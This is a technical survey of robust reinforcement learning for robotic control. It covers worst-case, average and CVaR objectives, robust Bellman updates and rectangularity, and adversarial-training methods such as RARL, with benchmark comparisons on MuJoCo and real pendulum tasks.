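# Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Changed Dynamics and Rewards: Methods and Benchmark Comparisons

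## What it means for a policy to be robust

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. The policy receives a score after each action, and training adjusts it to collect a higher total score over time. In robotics, this training usually happens in a simulator, because real robots are slow and they break. But no simulator matches the real world exactly. The real robot's torso may be heavier, the floor may be more slippery, or somebody may bump into the robot, and a policy that worked well in simulation can let it fall. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train policies that keep working when the environment differs from the one they learned in.

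"Keep working" is vague. There are several reasonable ways to define it exactly, and the choice of definition can change which of two policies counts as better. Stating these definitions takes a little notation.

### The decision process and the tasks

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a next state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ and pays a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The expected return of a policy is then

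$$J(\pi;P,r)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $J(\pi;P_0,r_0)$, where $P_0$ and $r_0$ are the dynamics and reward function of the nominal environment, in which the policy trains before any perturbation. This objective includes no bonus for randomness. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) notes that when the policy can see the full state, this problem always has a deterministic solution, meaning a policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

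Most experimental results on robustness come from a few walking tasks in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation lists eleven tasks, and four of them appear very often: *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah* and *Ant*. The details below come from the documentation pages for these four tasks and describe their current versions.

| Task | Body | Torques the policy sets | Numbers it observes | What ends an episode early |
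|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moving in a plane | 3 | 11 | torso below 0.7 in height, or tilted more than 0.2 radians |
| Walker2d | two legs, moving in a plane | 6 | 17 | torso outside heights 0.8 to 2.0, or tilted more than 1 radian |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, moving in a plane | 6 | 17 | nothing |
| Ant | four legs, in three dimensions | 8 | 105 | torso outside heights 0.2 to 1.0 |

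All four tasks reward forward speed and penalize large torques, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant also give one point per step for staying upright, so a hopper that stands still for a whole episode scores about 1,000, while a motionless cheetah scores about zero. A hopper that falls gets no further reward in that episode, whereas the cheetah can trip and carry on. A perturbation would therefore probably make returns fall sharply in Hopper and more gradually in HalfCheetah, which is a reason not to compare drops in raw points across tasks.

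The only built-in randomness is in the starting position and velocity. After that the simulation is deterministic, so $P_0$ puts all its probability on a single next state. A heavier torso changes that state.

The nominal environment can differ between versions of the same benchmark. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot has a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, while version 5 sets both to 1.9. Training a policy in version 4 and running it in version 5 therefore introduces an unintended change in friction.

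### The base algorithms, and which of them reward entropy

Most robust methods are additions to an ordinary learning algorithm, called the base algorithm. Common base algorithms train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates future returns. In three of the five algorithms below, the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

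DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains its critic on stored past experience and shifts a deterministic actor towards the actions with the highest estimated value. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) builds on DDPG with TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), which corrects DDPG's tendency to overestimate those values. TD3 trains two critics, uses the lower of their two estimates, and updates the actor less often than the critics. Both critics estimate value in the same environment, so using the lower estimate guards against errors in the critic but does not address changed physics.

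TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) train a stochastic policy and need fresh data from the current policy for nearly every update. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO achieves a similar effect with less computation by clipping the update.

SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses stored experience as DDPG does, but its actor is stochastic and it pursues a different goal. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, give the maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) objective as

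$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the policy's action probabilities are, and the entropy coefficient $\alpha$, also called the temperature, sets how heavily the objective weights entropy relative to reward. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. In each state, SAC moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. For two actions with Q-values of 10 and 9, the target probabilities are about 73% and 27% when $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha=0.1$, the better action's target probability is more than 99.99%.

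By the same arithmetic, the effect of $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten while keeping $\alpha$ fixed makes the policy far less random. Haarnoja and colleagues found that a badly chosen $\alpha$ can ruin performance, so they made the algorithm adjust it during training to hold the average entropy at a target.

Of the five algorithms, only SAC has entropy in its objective. DDPG and TD3 have deterministic actors, so they have no policy entropy to reward and explore by adding noise to the actions. PPO and TRPO are in between. Haarnoja and colleagues note that many on-policy methods use entropy as a regulariser without making it a goal. PPO's usual entropy bonus keeps the action distribution from narrowing too early in the sampled states. SAC's bonus is part of the return, so the critic's estimate for a state also includes the policy's expected entropy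 in later states. Some researchers argue that this makes SAC policies robust, which is a separate question from how the bonus works.

Policies have little room left to improve on the unperturbed MuJoCo tasks. The Farama Foundation's announcement *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* states that TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex of these problems, so we can no longer learn much about a policy from a high nominal score.

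### The robust objective

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a collection of possible dynamics and $\mathcal{R}$ a collection of possible reward functions. Together they form the uncertainty set. The robust objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P},\ r\in\mathcal{R}}\ J(\pi;P,r).$$

The inner part of the objective is a policy's worst-case return, which is its lowest expected return across all environments in the uncertainty set. The outer part selects the policy with the highest worst-case return. This can be read as a game in which a designer commits to a policy and an adversary, knowing the policy, picks the environment where it does worst. Even if no real adversary exists, the worst-case return provides a guarantee, since a policy with a worst-case return of 1,900 earns at least 1,900 on average in every environment in the set.

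The guarantee covers only expected returns. A policy with a high worst-case expected return may still have some episodes with very low returns in each environment, as long as other episodes keep the average high.

The set is usually either a range of physical parameters, such as a torso mass between half and twice the nominal value, or a ball around the nominal environment. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa et al., 2026) defines the ball for rewards as all $\tilde r$ with $D(r_0-\tilde r)\le\epsilon$, where $D$ measures discrepancy and $\epsilon$ is the adversary's budget. A budget of zero normally gives ordinary reinforcement learning. If the budget is too large, the objective no longer helps to choose between policies. For example, if the set includes a floor too slippery to walk on, all policies have nearly the same poor worst-case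 performance.

Perturbation budgets are hard to compare across methods. Some apply to each step separately, while in the sets that Eysenbach and Levine study, the limit holds in expectation over a trajectory, so the adversary can concentrate nearly all of the perturbation on a few states. A large distance from the nominal reward also doesn't necessarily have a large effect on behaviour. Liu and colleagues give a toy problem in which two actions lead to the same next state, so only the difference between their rewards matters. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 rank the policies the same way as 0.6 and 0.9, but they are different perturbations in an uncertainty set over raw rewards.

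### Worst case, average and CVaR

Domain randomisation, which trains on simulator parameters drawn at random, normally aims at something else, the average return over a distribution of environments:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[J(\pi;P,r_0)\big].$$

Here the designer must supply probabilities $\mu$, whereas the robust objective needs only a set. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two objectives and averages the return over a given fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. A fraction of 100% gives the plain average, and CVaR approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks. The cases may be environments or individual episodes, but only CVaR over episodes penalises low returns caused by chance within a single environment.

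To see how much the criteria can differ, suppose an experimenter runs two policies at three torso masses (nominal, somewhat heavier and much heavier) and treats them as equally likely.

| Invented example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return at nominal mass | 3000 | 2200 |
| Return at somewhat heavier mass | 3000 | 2100 |
| Return at much heavier mass | 500 | 1900 |
| Average | 2167 | 2067 |
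| CVaR, worst two-thirds of cases | 1750 | 2000 |
| Worst case | 500 | 1900 |

Policy A is better on average, but policy B is much better in the worst case. B also has the better CVaR over the worst two-thirds, and would keep that lead until the fraction reached seven-eighths. B scores 800 points lower than A in the nominal environment in exchange for better performance with the heavy torso.

Neither verdict is very stable. If the probability of the heaviest torso rises from 33% to 38% and the other two stay equally likely, B wins on the average as well. Removing that torso from the uncertainty set makes A win on the worst case, 3000 to 2100. Arguments about whether a method is robust are often about the uncertainty set or the probabilities, and choosing a criterion does little to help a designer who has no good grounds for choosing either.

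Researchers seldom compute the true minimum return. They usually report a perturbation sweep, in which they freeze the policy, vary a mass or friction coefficient step by step, and record the return at each setting. Sweeps tend to overstate a policy's robustness because the lowest return they find can be above the true minimum but never below it. The most harmful setting may lie between grid points or require changing two parameters at once.

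### Kinds of perturbation

A fixed parameter change gives a physical constant a new value for the whole episode. *NS-Gym* (2025), a simulation framework for changing environments, supports such changes in standard tasks. In Hopper it can change gravity, the masses of the torso, thigh and foot, floor friction and joint damping, but in Ant it can change only gravity and the torso's mass. An adversary limited to fixed changes must choose them before the episode begins and cannot react to what happens afterwards.

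An adversary that applies forces during an episode can observe the current state and push when the hopper is least able to recover. It can also push steadily, so an optimal adversary does at least as much damage as a constant push of the same strength.

When actions are altered, the policy chooses $a_t$ but the environment carries out a different action $\tilde a_t$. Weak or badly calibrated motors have this effect, as does an adversary with partial control of the joints. To the policy, this is equivalent to a change in the dynamics, because the same chosen action now has a different result. But altered actions cover a narrower range of changes, since they can only produce motions that the robot's own motors could have produced. They cannot make the floor slippery, for example.

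*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) groups parameter changes and outside forces as dynamics shift, separate from action shift and reward shift. It also distinguishes perturbations that are drawn at random, set by hand, or chosen by an adversary. The same change in torso mass can arise in any of these ways, and its source, more than its size, determines which criterion is natural. Attacks on the policy's observations are a different problem, because they leave the environment unchanged and give the policy false readings of it.

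Changing the reward alters what counts as success but keeps the body and the floor the same. The term covers two different kinds of experiment, and Liu and colleagues ran both. In their locomotion tests, they corrupted the reward during training by adding random shifts, so that moving backwards could also be rewarded, and then scored the finished policies with the original reward. In Reacher, where the goal is to reach a target position, they trained on the nominal reward and changed it only at evaluation, by moving the target and scoring the policy against the new position.

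A learner trained on a corrupted reward has inaccurate information about a fixed goal and may learn the wrong behaviour. If the reward instead changes at evaluation, the learner had accurate information about the original goal, and its policy is robust if it still behaves acceptably under a similar new one. The max-min formula can describe both cases if one centres the uncertainty set on the reward the learner saw and assumes that the reward used for scoring lies within the budget. Success in one experiment is still weak evidence about the other, because only corruption during training interferes with the learning itself.

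## Worst-case value updates

Maximising the worst-case return directly seems impractical, because evaluating a single policy requires searching the whole uncertainty set, and every change to the policy requires a new search. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) showed that a small change to the ordinary value update solves the problem, provided the set has a certain structure. Both papers study what researchers now call a robust Markov decision process, which has the usual states, actions and rewards but a set of possible next-state distributions instead of a single nominal one.

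### The robust Bellman update

An ordinary value method keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action and improves it by looking one step ahead:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_0}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s')=\max_b Q(s',b).$$

The robust Bellman update changes only the average:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big].$$

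Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the next-state distributions that the adversary may use after action $a$ in state $s$. The learner scores each possible next state by the value of its best action. It then finds the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ with the lowest average score, discounts that average and adds the reward.

A planner repeats this update for all states and actions until the estimates converge. Convergence is guaranteed because each sweep multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the remaining error halves at least every 69 sweeps, the same guarantee as for the ordinary method. The final estimates give the best achievable worst-case return, and taking the action with the highest $Q$ in each state achieves it. The method needs more computation than the ordinary one because every update includes a minimisation.

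Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. Ignoring the reward and the discount, the ordinary update gives 9. The robust update gives a lower value, and how much lower depends on the shape of the uncertainty set.

| Uncertainty set | Worst probabilities for the two states | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 8 |
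| KL divergence, radius 0.044 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 8 |
| Contamination, 20% | 0.72 and 0.28 | 7.2 |

Total variation measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability from the good state to the bad one. Under contamination, the nominal dynamics apply 80% of the time and the adversary picks the next state the other 20%, so the worst-case value is $0.8\times 9=7.2$.

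These losses recur at every step, so a radius that looks small for one update can describe a very harsh environment. If the bad state is a fall from which the robot can't get up, a total-variation radius of 0.1 lets the adversary add a 10% risk of falling to each step. Even a policy that never falls in the nominal environment would then have about a 0.5% chance of staying up for the first 50 steps of a 1,000-step Hopper episode.

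### What nominal samples can reveal

The minimisation seems to need data from every environment in the set, but a learner usually has data only from the nominal one. For a set based on KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, there is an equivalent "dual" form:

$$\min_{P:\ \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\epsilon\Big\}.$$

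The right side averages only over $P_0$, so samples from the nominal environment are enough to estimate it. It also replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, $\beta$. The exponential gives extra weight to low-value next states, and a smaller $\beta$ makes that weighting more extreme. In the example above, the best $\beta$ is about 12.3, and the right side equals $8.55 - 0.55 = 8$. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that with sets of this kind, the robust recursion takes only slightly more computation than the ordinary one.

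But reweighting nominal samples can't produce a next state that the nominal environment never produces, such as the slightly shifted one that results from a heavier torso. The standard MuJoCo tasks are deterministic after the starting position, so a KL set around $P_0$ contains only $P_0$, and the exact robust update is the ordinary one. Total variation and contamination have the opposite problem, because they can send the robot to any state, however far away.

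### Rectangularity

The robust update lets the adversary choose from $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ independently of its choices elsewhere. Iyengar needed this structure, called rectangularity, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui. The full uncertainty set must contain every combination of the separate choices, just as a rectangle contains every combination of horizontal and vertical coordinates within its limits. In the strongest version, $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair.

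Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choices in another. The worst case for a whole episode therefore splits into a worst case for each step, and the planner can solve many small minimisations instead of one large one. Without rectangularity, finding the best robust policy can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

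Real perturbations are rarely rectangular. A torso has one mass for the whole episode, but a rectangular adversary can make it heavy at take-off and light at landing. For example, suppose a robot walks down a corridor and back in a steady wind, earning 15 on the leg with the wind behind it and 5 on the leg against it. The trip earns 20 whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular adversary can turn the wind around halfway so that the robot faces it both ways, so the robust update values the trip at 10. A policy based on this value would choose to stand still for a reward of 12, which is worse in every wind that can actually occur. The value of 10 is still a valid lower bound on the trip's return, but relying on it makes the policy too cautious.

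*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) studies $s$-rectangularity, a weaker condition than $(s,a)$-rectangularity. The adversary still chooses separately at each state, but it makes one joint choice for all actions there. Suppose two actions are each worth 10 and the adversary can reduce either value to 0, but not both. A policy that always takes the same action gets 0 in the worst case, while one that picks between them with a fair coin gets an expected 5. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity the adversary could reduce both values to 0, so randomizing would not help. The best policy may therefore have to be random under $s$-rectangularity, whereas a deterministic policy is always good enough under $(s,a)$-rectangularity.

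*Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* (Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément, 2023) allows the adversary's choices at different states to depend on each other. The transition probabilities at every state are known mixtures of a few shared distributions, which the adversary chooses independently of one another. Changing one distribution affects every state that uses it, and efficient algorithms still exist. The model suits problems where the uncertainty comes from a few common causes, but it isn't obviously suited to a changed torso mass, because a heavier hopper's next position isn't a mixture of a few fixed possibilities.

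### Taking the minimum with neural networks

Tables of values don't work for continuous control, and no learner can search every distribution over a hopper's next position. The simplest way around this is to take the worst of a few simulators. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, did this with MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), an actor-critic algorithm. Their agent acts only in the nominal environment. For each stored state and action, three simulators with different physical parameters compute the next state, and the critic trains towards the lowest of the three values:

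$$r_t+\gamma\min_{i\in\{1,2,3\}}Q\big(s'_i,a'_i\big),\qquad a'_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'_i).$$

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. A "soft-robust" variant uses the average over the three simulators instead of the minimum. The main experiments also penalise the policy for moving away from its previous version, which is a different form of regularisation from SAC's entropy bonus.

Mankowitz and colleagues compared these agents on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, training each agent five times for 30,000 episodes. They tested the agents on three parameter values that they hadn't trained on. For the walker, the simulators had thighs of 0.225, 0.2375 and 0.25 metres, and the test thighs measured 0.35, 0.375 and 0.4 metres. Robust MPO beat the non-robust version on all nine tasks. Soft-robust MPO beat the non-robust version on every task except the cheetah, but never beat the fully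 robust version. The returns appear only as bar charts, so the size of these differences is hard to read precisely.

The robust agent sees three next states per update, so it might do better simply because it has more data. To check this, the experimenters gave the non-robust agent three times as many episodes on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, but it didn't improve. On the same tasks, both robust variants also did much better than domain randomisation with one actor in each of the three simulators. The soft-robust variant doesn't take a minimum, so worst-case reasoning can't fully explain these results.

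Performance depended heavily on the choice of training simulators. In the pendulum task, the training arms were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres long and the test arms were 1.5 to 1.7 metres. Lengthening the longest training arm towards the test range improved performance. In the cart task, where the test poles were 2.0 to 2.3 metres long, extending the longest training pole to 3.5 metres made the robust agent worse, although it still outperformed the non-robust one. The main experiments always used the smallest value in the set as the nominal environment, which put the non-robust agent far from the test conditions. When the nominal environment used a middle or large pole instead, all the agents performed about equally well on the cart task.

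Robust MPO needs simulators that it can set to any state. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, avoid this with robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which learns from a fixed dataset collected in the nominal environment. It uses a total-variation set, which has a dual form of its own. They assume that the environment has a fail state worth zero, such as a robot lying on the floor. The training target is then

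$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\epsilon)\,g(s,a)-\max\{g(s,a)-V(s'),\,0\}\Big],$$

where a second neural network learns the $g$ that makes the bracket as large as possible on average. In the two-state example the best $g$ is 10, which gives $0.9\times10-0.1\times10=8$, as before. Each iteration first trains $g$ on the dataset and then fits $Q$ to the new targets.

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole, another pole-balancing task, and on the MuJoCo tasks Hopper and Half-Cheetah. They collected 100,000 transitions for CartPole and a million for each MuJoCo task, and chose $\epsilon$ from values between 0.2 and 0.6. When a random disturbance changed CartPole's actions 40% of the time, RFQI's average return was 75% higher than that of ordinary fitted Q-iteration. It was about the same as that of a soft-robust online method, though that method needs data from several environments. As Hopper's leg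 joint became stiffer, RFQI's return barely changed at first, then fell more slowly than that of the non-robust methods.

It isn't clear that worst-case reasoning produced these gains. In a deterministic environment, the best $g(s,a)$ is $V(s')$, so the target reduces to $r+\gamma(1-\epsilon)V(s')$, which is the ordinary update with a smaller discount factor. CartPole is deterministic, and the best $\epsilon$ there was 0.5, which turns a discount factor of 0.99 into 0.495. An exact solution would therefore give almost no weight to rewards more than a few steps ahead. The trained networks only approximate that solution, so some of the benefit may come from the approximation.

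RFQI also has a proof that its policy approaches the best robust policy as the dataset grows, if the data covers the states that other policies would visit. But the error bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million at $\gamma=0.99$. With a million transitions, the bound is far larger than the greatest possible return, so the proof supports the method in principle but guarantees nothing about these experiments. Chen and colleagues, whose library includes RFQI, found that robust methods had smaller effects, relative to standard algorithms, offline than online.

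### Pushing the state towards lower values

The critic itself can also show where a bad next state lies. Its gradient points towards states of higher value, so an adversary with a limited push does the most damage by pushing the other way. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, built robust fitted value iteration on this idea. In continuous time, the worst disturbance of size $\epsilon$ to the state's motion is

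$$\xi=-\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_s V(s)}{\|\nabla_s V(s)\|},$$

which takes no search to find. Similar formulas cover disturbed actions, false observations and wrong physical parameters, which the adversary could move by up to 15%. The method needs the robot's equations of motion, and the motion must depend linearly on the action once the state is given. Many rigid-body robots satisfy this.

Lutter and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them on two real machines, a cart with a pole and a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum hanging freely from its end. The task was to swing the pendulum up and balance it. The table compares robust fitted value iteration with the same method without an adversary, before any change to the weights. Rewards are negative, so numbers nearer zero are better.

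| System | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum | −32.7 | −30.5 |
| Simulated cart and pole | −27.1 | −24.2 |
| Simulated Furuta pendulum | −41.3 | −27.7 |
| Real cart and pole | −74.1 | −143.7 |
| Real Furuta pendulum | −278.0 | −82.1 |

The robust policy did somewhat worse in every simulation, as expected of a cautious policy. On the real cart it swung the pole up every time, while the non-robust policy succeeded in 73% of trials. SAC with domain randomisation succeeded in 40% or 100% of trials, depending on the starting positions used in training, but its average reward was below −290 in both cases. When the experimenters attached weights to the pendulums, the robust policy's best runs hardly changed on either machine, while the other methods' best runs got worse.

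The robust policy scored poorly on the real Furuta pendulum because small delays in the control loop made it switch rapidly between large actions while balancing. About 90% of its action cost came from this phase. The policy reacts to small deviations with nearly full force, which overcame friction on the cart and helped with wrong masses but made the delays more harmful. Training had guarded it against wrong masses and several other disturbances, but not against delays.

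An adversary that is too strong can also prevent learning. The results above come from a version that trains on states from the whole range of possible positions. A second version, trained only on states that its own policy reached, failed once the adversary exceeded 30% of its full strength on the cart or 10% on the Furuta pendulum. The adversary kept this version from ever balancing the pendulum, so it never received the reward for balancing. The first version learned even with the adversary at full strength, so the failure came from exploration rather than from the robust objective.

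Adding the adversary after training avoids that difficulty. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) starts with an agent that has already learned a policy, a value function and a model of the nominal environment. Before each action, the agent uses its model to simulate several steps ahead. After each simulated step, a few gradient updates shift the predicted state towards lower value, within a fixed distance. The agent then picks the action that does best in these worsened simulations, without retraining any of its networks. Simulations become unreliable in states unlike the training data, so the planner stops a simulation as soon as the next-state predictions of several separately trained models differ too much.

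Herremans and colleagues trained agents from five random seeds on Hopper and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. They varied torso mass and friction in Hopper, and joint damping and gear ratio in Reacher, and ran each agent for 20 episodes at every setting. The planner reduced the loss of return in every case, including when two parameters changed at once. Planning without the pessimistic shifts often gave no benefit, although it accounted for a good part of the improvement in Reacher. Without the disagreement check, the planner did worse than the original policy in Reacher. In Hopper, a moderately larger shift helped, but doubling it from the chosen 0.06 to 0.12 lowered performance.

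Only a one-step version of this planner matches the robust Bellman update. With longer plans, the adversary lowers the value learned in the nominal environment rather than the true worst-case value, so there is no guarantee. According to the paper, the two values often agree about what is dangerous, since a fall ends the episode in both cases. Speed is a more practical limit. Hopper needs a new action every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, but planning 20 steps ahead took at least 0.09 seconds per action, even on a fast graphics card, and the experiments planned 40 steps ahead. Reacher, with five-step plans, ran in roughly real time.

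### Replacing the minimum with a penalty

For some uncertainty sets there is no need to search for the worst case at all. If the set is a ball, the adversary's best move is straight towards lower value until it reaches the edge. The loss is then the ball's radius times the slope in that direction. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, use this to turn the robust update for a policy $\pi$ into an ordinary update with a penalty:

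$$v(s)\leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'\sim P_0}\big[r_0(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big]-\|\pi_s\|\big(\epsilon_r+\gamma\,\epsilon_P\|v\|\big).$$

The budgets $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_P$ limit changes to the reward and the dynamics. The term $\|\pi_s\|$ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. It equals 1 for a deterministic policy and about 0.71 for a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, so random policies receive a smaller penalty. When only the reward is uncertain, the penalty depends on the policy alone, much like an entropy bonus. Uncertain dynamics add $\|v\|$, the length of the vector of all state values, because sending the robot to the wrong state can lose more value when state values are larger.

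Derman and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 squares. Evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with explicit minimisation, and both gave the same values. Full planning took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and about 100 seconds with explicit minimisation. The experiment did not measure performance in changed environments.

The penalty is exact for a set that is more pessimistic than it may seem, because the ball doesn't require the altered probabilities to add up to 1. The adversary can therefore lower one probability without raising another. In the two-state example, with a single available action and $\epsilon_P=0.1$, the good state's probability falls to 0.8 while the bad state's stays at 0.1, which gives a penalty of 1 and a value of 8. If both states were worth 10, no change in the dynamics could affect the value as long as the probabilities added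 up to 1, but the penalty would still lower it to about 8.6.

The convergence proof also requires the radius $\epsilon_P$ to be less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of states. For 25 states and a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is about 0.002. A continuous task has no finite list of states from which to compute $\|v\|$, so a learner has to approximate the penalty as well.

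## Training against an adversary that applies forces

The methods above look for the worst next state at each step, using a value function and some description of what could go wrong. Another family of methods trains a second policy, the adversary, to push the robot during training. The designer chooses where and how hard the adversary may push, but doesn't need to list the masses or friction values that might change.

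### Disturbance attenuation as a game

The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering that designs controllers for unpredictable disturbances. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at time $t$, and let $y_t$ collect the quantities that should stay small, such as position errors and control effort. For a system that starts at rest, the designer requires

$$\sup_{w\neq 0}\ \frac{\sum_t \|y_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|w_t\|^2}\ \le\ \kappa^2 .$$

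The left side is the largest amplification that any disturbance can achieve, so a smaller $\kappa$ means a stronger guarantee. Multiplying out the fraction turns the requirement into a game:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{w}\ \sum_t\big(\|y_t\|^2-\kappa^2\|w_t\|^2\big).$$

An opponent chooses the disturbance. Its score rises with the errors the disturbance causes and falls by $\kappa^2$ for each unit of squared disturbance. The controller meets the requirement if no disturbance gives the opponent a positive score.

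Modelling errors fit into the same game. If the simulator predicts one next state and the real robot reaches another, the difference counts as $w_t$, whether a heavy torso or a slippery floor caused it. Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought this idea into reinforcement learning. Their method trains a controller, a disturbing agent and a critic together. With rewards instead of errors, the objective is

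$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\kappa^2\|w_t\|^2\Big],\qquad w_t\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s_t),$$

where $\nu$ is the adversary's policy. On a pendulum swing-up task, their controller coped with changes in weight and friction that defeated an ordinary one. Lee (2025) built a similar game into TD3 and found that it tracked a quadrotor's path better than DDPG, SAC or ordinary TD3 in simulation.

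### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to neural-network policies and the MuJoCo tasks. Their method, RARL, drops the price on disturbances and limits the force instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu:\ \|w_t\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\Big].$$

The policy and the adversary play a zero-sum game, because the adversary's reward at each step is the negative of the policy's. Both players see the current state and act at the same time. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own.

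Training alternates between the two players:

1. Both networks start with random weights.
2. The adversary's network stays fixed while the policy trains for several updates on episodes that include the adversary's pushes.
3. The policy stays fixed while the adversary trains for several updates on new episodes.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for 500 rounds on most tasks.

TRPO trains both players, each of which has a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The adversary has to keep learning because a policy could memorise the pushes of a fixed adversary.

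Pinto and colleagues hand-picked the points where the adversary pushes, aiming at each robot's weak spots. They treat the maximum force as the setting that controls how pessimistic training is, but give no figures for it. A stronger adversary produces worse episodes, so they compare increasing the force to optimising CVaR over a smaller fraction of cases. The comparison is loose, since a force limit doesn't correspond to any particular fraction.

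The adversaries learned sensible tactics. When the pole on a cart was already tilting, the adversary pushed it further in the same direction. In Hopper, the adversary held the foot back when it was in the air and pushed it upward when it was on the ground, which reduced friction.

### What RARL achieved in 2017

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO. The table gives the return of the best policy from each group in the nominal environment, with no adversary present. Swimmer is a three-link robot that moves through a fluid.

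| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was 7% better in HalfCheetah and 8% better in Walker2d, and about 1% worse in Swimmer and Hopper. Its average over all 50 policies was higher in all four tasks. Robust policies normally give up some nominal return, so the adversary probably also helped with ordinary learning. At the time, many TRPO runs on Walker2d never produced a stable walk, so ordinary learning had much room to improve.

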